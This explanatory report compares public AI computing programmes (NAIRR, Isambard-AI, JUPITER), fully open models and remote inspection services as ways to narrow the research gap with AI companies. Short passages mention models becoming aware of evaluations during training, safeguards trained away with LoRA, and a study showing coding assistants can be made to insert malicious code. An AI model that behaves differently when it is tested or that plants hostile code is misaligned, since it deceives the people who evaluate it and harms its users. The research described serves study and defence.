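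The conflict of interest is most serious when a company judges its own results, because it gains from concluding that a model is safe enough to sell. The company also controls the evidence, and Strauss and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits and competitors discourages companies from sharing records of how their systems behave in use. In their sample, only 67 company papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion and medical use, compared with 217 from the universities, even though the companies have far better data. These counts are rough because they rely on keywords in titles and abstracts.

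Outside checks can reduce the problem. Anyone with a few GPUs can rerun the automated researchers' methods on the same small models and see whether they work. But people outside Anthropic can't repeat the test on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so they have to rely on the company's own report.

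## What do public computing and open models change?

Public computing gives some academics access to far more GPUs than they could buy, but it has hardly narrowed the gap with the largest companies. Open models let outsiders study a capable model in depth, though not the closed models that OpenAI or Anthropic sell.

The table rates the main remedies by the gap each could close. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the weights, the training data, the training code and checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved during training).

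| Remedy | Companies and universities | Rich and poor universities | Outsiders and closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public computers | Narrow it a little | Narrow it if poorer universities get the time | No effect |
| Open-weight models | Save universities the cost of training | Help groups that can run them | Offer a substitute, without the training history |
| Fully open models | Also make training research cheaper | Help groups that can run them | Offer a weaker substitute, with the history |
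| Remote inspection of large models | Saves hardware | Helps a lot, since users need little hardware | No effect unless developers take part |
| Computing for safety research | Narrows it for a few groups | Depends on who gets the grants | No effect |

### The American research resource

In 2020, Congress asked for a plan for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared service that would give American researchers computing, data and training. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, in three rounds of $750 million. The organisation running the service would get $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators would get $5 million a year.

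A server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2024. At that price, $750 million would buy 24,000 H100s if none of it were spent on buildings, electricity, data or staff. Three such rounds would buy 72,000, or about 4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Later rounds would buy better chips, but OpenAI would also be buying better chips.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024, using mostly existing public machines and donations. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reported that NSF had invested $30 million and that companies were contributing goods and services worth $80 million a year. NAIRR still had no permanent legal status in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced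 a bill to establish it.

Donors to the NAIRR Pilot include Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies on the richer side of the compute divide therefore supply part of the remedy, and they can stop at any time. A presentation by the pilot listed some cloud offers as "on pause", apparently those of Nvidia, Amazon and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic provide black-box access to their models.

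In 2024, CSET estimated that the pilot's first machines had a combined speed equal to about 5,000 H100s. But Summit, an old supercomputer due to close that October, provided 87.5% of that, and the other machines together equalled only about 600 H100s. AI researchers also had to share the largest machines with researchers in other sciences. The time set aside for AI projects came to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

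The pilot supported over 250 research projects in its first year. Split equally among 250 projects, the computing time comes to about what four H100s would do in seven weeks if they also ran at full speed. This estimate is rough because the pilot later added other machines and some projects got far more time than others. But it suggests that a typical project got a useful addition to its own GPUs, well short of a company's resources.

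Researchers wanted much more computing time. OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot, reports in *One Year In* that they requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year. OpenAI's chips could supply that many H100-hours in about two and a half days.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators by mid-2026. That September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will run a single website for users, provide training and support, and coordinate the organisations that supply computing.

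The new centre's $35 million can't pay for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so it is fairer to compare it with the Task Force's budget for running the service. The centre gets $7 million a year, which is 11% to 13% of that budget and still a large cut. Comparing the $35 million with the $2.6 billion plan misleadingly suggests that the government cut the project by almost 99%.

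OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $35 million every six hours. This comparison also needs care, because OpenAI's money pays for the chips themselves and much of the computing is for customers. The full NAIRR plan would have cost about $433 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's expected spending. If only half of that spending went to research, the plan would still amount to less than 2% of that half. In a 2023 Brookings article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson had already called the plan modest compared with industry's spending, which was much lower then.

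### British and European machines

Britain and the EU have bought large new machines for their researchers. The main computer in Britain's AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each GH200 includes a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so this one machine is slightly bigger than the original NAIRR pilot. The resource also has a smaller machine in Cambridge. In 2025, the government said it would expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

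The EU and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips, and EuroHPC has older machines in Finland, Italy and Spain. It has also set up "AI factories", which offer researchers and companies computing time and technical help. The European Commission announced plans in 2025 for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but private investors would pay for much of that and would presumably want much of the computing time.

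JUPITER has about 1.4% as many chips as OpenAI had H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Isambard-AI has about 0.3%. That makes both look negligible, but they could handle surprisingly large training runs. With 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second from each chip, JUPITER would take

4.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 440,000 seconds

or about five days to match the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2. Isambard-AI would need about three weeks. Grok 4's run would take JUPITER about 20 months.

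European researchers already have the hardware for a single training run on the scale of a good Chinese open-weight model. But they lack permission to take over a whole national machine for weeks while climate scientists and physicists wait. They would also need engineers to keep the run going, and more computing time for the experiments that come before it.

### Who gets the computing time?

Public computing could widen the gap among universities if the richest ones win most of the computing time. According to Allen and Taufer, R1 (research-intensive) universities had about 71% of the users and three-quarters of the computing time on the older national systems from 2014 to 2023. The average R1 user used only about 20% more time than the average user from elsewhere, so R1 universities' large share of the time comes mainly from having most of the users.

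The NAIRR pilot had a similar pattern in its first year. OpenMined reports that 69% of requests came from R1 universities, 22% from other institutions and 5% from non-profits. These figures count requests rather than users, so it is hard to say whether the pilot did better or worse than the older systems, but there is no sign of a big change.

These shares alone don't show that the allocation was unfair. If R1 universities employ 70% of the researchers who could use a supercomputer, then 71% of users is proportionate. R1 universities also differ widely in funding. Allen and Taufer compared 146 of them by whether their state qualifies for an NSF programme for places with little research funding. The median computing research budget was $6.1 million for universities in qualifying states and $14.9 million for the rest. A high R1 share therefore doesn't show whether nearly all the computing time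 went to the richest universities or some went to fairly poor ones.

The design of a public computing programme affects who can use it. ACCESS, the NSF programme that now allocates time on national systems, grants small requests quickly and reserves competitive review for large ones, which helps researchers who have never used a supercomputer and have no staff to write proposals. ACCESS has served 2,082 institutions since September 2022 and has twice as many projects as its predecessor, XSEDE (ACCESS, 2026). Its current funding ends in 2027.

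NSF's new regional hubs are riskier for poorer areas. NSF will spend $100 million on up to ten hubs, but its money is for coordination, training and course development. States, universities, companies and charities are supposed to build and operate the computers. A state with a rich university and a generous donor could therefore get a good machine, while a state without them could struggle to put together a proposal. Short deadlines can also favour universities that already have teams and partners. Allen and Taufer point to a $293 million Department of Energy programme whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened.

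### Can researchers use what they get?

More GPUs may also do little for a group without engineers or data. Some old evidence points to waste. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) counted XSEDE allocations by field. In the category "CIE", apparently computer and information science, 1,194 of 2,269 allocations (53%) went unused. The unused share was 19% in mathematics and the physical sciences, and 22% to 25% in the other large fields.

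An unused allocation doesn't necessarily leave a machine idle, because the centre can give the time to someone else. Computer scientists may also have asked for small amounts to try a system and then found another that suited them better. The data also predate the current surge in demand for GPUs. Brookings reports that Canada's national platform could meet only 20% of academic demand for GPUs around 2022, and the requests to the NAIRR pilot suggest a similar shortage. Researchers may ask for more than they need, but it seems unlikely that half of today's GPU time would go unused.

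Staffing is a more serious problem. In Gelles and colleagues' survey, far more researchers said they would spend extra money on people first than on compute first, and many academic groups lack the engineers to run large jobs. The NAIRR Operations Center's plans for training and support are therefore more useful than they sound, although $7 million a year won't pay for many engineers.

Limited access to data also holds back some projects. According to OpenMined, participants at the pilot's first annual meeting heard that restricted datasets are 10,000 to a million times larger than open ones. OpenMined has an interest in this point because it makes software for analysing data that people can't share directly. But medical researchers certainly face the problem, since an AI project with free GPUs may still be unable to use a hospital's records.

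### What the programmes have achieved

Most published results are user counts and descriptions of promising projects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by early 2026. One group trained a model to identify crop pests from a collection of more than 134 million images. Another, at Cornell, built a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots. The group found that the systems do badly on complicated knots and presented the work at NeurIPS.

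These examples show that people used the resource for real research, but not how much of that research would have happened anyway. A group good enough to win an allocation might have found GPUs elsewhere, and NSF naturally picks its successes to publicize. ACCESS lists 4,542 publications that cite it, but that count doesn't show how much of the work depended on it either.

The best estimate of how public computing affects research output is still Boudou and McKeon's finding that a 10% larger XSEDE allocation led to about 15% more papers. That is encouraging for public computing in general, but the projects came from many sciences, and all already had some supercomputer time. The finding provides little evidence about what happens when a small college gets access for the first time.

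The Task Force wanted to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation, which could have answered such questions. The new operations centre's announced duties include collecting feedback from users and identifying the obstacles they face. That is useful but leaves out everyone who never applied. CSET concluded in 2024 that it was unclear how far the pilot would narrow the gap, and nobody seems to have published an evaluation that settles the question.

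### What fully open models add

Two of the best-known fully open models are OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Apertus came out in 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens using the public supercomputer Alps. By the rule 6 × parameters × tokens, training the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. Public institutions can therefore do a training run of that size, although Apertus is a much weaker model than DeepSeek's.

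Researchers with only a model's weights can find out what it does and look for the internal activity responsible. If they also have the training data, they can investigate where the behaviour came from. For example, if a model answers a test question correctly, they can check whether that question was in the data.

Checkpoints help show when a behaviour appeared. Apollo Research needed OpenAI's cooperation to measure how evaluation awareness rose during a training run. With a fully open model, anyone can run the same test on each checkpoint, plot the results, and look at what the model was learning when the curve started to rise.

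A researcher can also change the training data and see whether the result changes. Suppose someone suspects that a model recognises tests because it has read many articles about AI evaluation. They could take a late checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters, remove those articles from the next 100 billion tokens and continue training. This takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about a month on four H100s, plus another month for a comparison run with the articles left in. Training the model twice from the beginning would take many times longer. So checkpoints save compute as well as providing information, and this is probably their biggest benefit for universities.

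The main weakness of fully open models is that they are not at the frontier, so researchers can't use their complete training records to find the cause of a behaviour that appears only in stronger models. For now, researchers often have to choose between a more capable open-weight model with an unknown training history and a less capable model with a known one.

Open models also need continued funding for new versions. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia together promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years to build open models for science, more than four times the award for the NAIRR Operations Center. Roughly half of the money comes from Nvidia, which sells GPUs and so benefits when more people train models. Its interests currently fit well with open research, but it has no obligation to continue funding after the five years.

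### Inspecting large models remotely

Even a free model is hard to study if it doesn't fit on a research group's machines. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and needs 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, slightly more than ten H100s can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded project at Northeastern University, lets many researchers share one running copy of a model.

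The researcher writes a short program on an ordinary computer, specifying the model's input and which internal numbers to read or change. The program goes to a server that already has the model in memory. The server runs the model, makes the requested changes partway through the calculation and returns the results. For example, the researcher could record the activity in one layer for a truthful answer, add it to the same layer while the model is writing a false answer, and see whether the answer changes.

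This shared service is a much better use of scarce GPUs than giving ten to every group, because most interpretability experiments need the model for only a few minutes at a time. NSF says the service will use NAIRR resources and DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois. David Bau, who leads the project, argued in a speech at the pilot's 2025 meeting that NAIRR shouldn't be "a shopping bag for GPUs" but the basis for shared research. A small college with no cluster may benefit more from a service like this than from raw computing time that nobody there knows how to use.

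The service can run only models whose weights it has. In principle, OpenAI or Anthropic could offer the same thing for closed models and keep the weights on their own machines. The difficulty is that internal activity can reveal the weights. Many steps in a network have the form

y = Wx

where x is a list of numbers going in, W is a table of weights and y is the result. If x has 5,000 entries, a user who can read x and y for 5,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve for the whole table. A developer would therefore have to limit how much each user can read, or return only summaries such as averages. That might rule out some experiments, but it would still allow far more than text-only access does.

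Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that NAIRR could help set standard rules for giving researchers controlled access to companies' models. NAIRR would be quite well suited to this because the companies are already partners and it already handles applications from academics, but it cannot force a company to agree.

### Computing for safety researchers

Some programmes provide computing specifically for safety research. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, opened a free cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers. The cluster is roughly as fast as 80 to 100 H100s, a negligible fraction of OpenAI's computing power. But two of its eight-GPU machines together have enough memory to run DeepSeek-V3.1, which a laboratory with four H100s can't do, and the whole cluster could support a few dozen fine-tuning projects at once.

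Some grants from AISI's Alignment Project include both money and computing. A group can use the money to hire an engineer, which avoids part of the staffing problem. Most groups would presumably do better with a good engineer and fewer GPUs than with GPUs alone.

A small amount of computing power can achieve more in safety research than in building frontier models, as the work on emergent misalignment showed. A programme with a few hundred GPUs can't produce a competitor to GPT-6 Astra, but it can support many safety studies of this kind. However, researchers still need a company's permission to study its own training run or abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

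### Could this make AI more dangerous?

One objection to cheap computing and open models is that they also help people who want to make AI more capable, or to misuse it. The objection is strongest for open weights, because a developer can't take back a capable model once it is published, and users can train away its safeguards with a method that needs little computing power, such as LoRA. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and they can already help people build working cyberattacks.

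Fully open models currently add less to this risk because they are weaker. Their data and code could help others train models, but the Chinese companies that publish the weights of much stronger models don't need that help. The argument for caution would be stronger if a fully open model caught up.

Public computing is easier to control than open models. The operator can ask what a project is for, watch how it uses the machine and end its access. The Task Force proposed that NAIRR screen projects with the help of an ethics board, mainly to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. A review for dangerous capabilities would need different experts and would slow down applications, which programmes such as ACCESS have tried to speed up.

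Besiroglu and colleagues would give priority on public machines to work that companies are likely to neglect. They list scrutiny and interpretability of large models, safety and security research, open models for unprofitable problems such as neglected tropical diseases, and exploratory research that might lead to new approaches to AI.

Exploratory research doesn't fit well with concern about dangerous AI. If a university found a much better way to train models, it would publish the method, and the companies with the most chips could immediately use it on a scale the university could not. That might be good for science and the economy, but it would speed up the development of AI capabilities and could widen the compute divide. People who worry mainly about dangerous AI should therefore want public computing to go to scrutiny and safety first, while those who worry about lock-in have good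 reason to fund new ideas too.

Even safety projects can't be sorted perfectly into harmless and dangerous ones. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used computing from NAIRR to build a tool that tests whether an attacker can make AI coding assistants slip malicious code into their work. They found that it was possible. Developers can learn about the weakness from this result, but attackers can also learn that the attack is worth trying.
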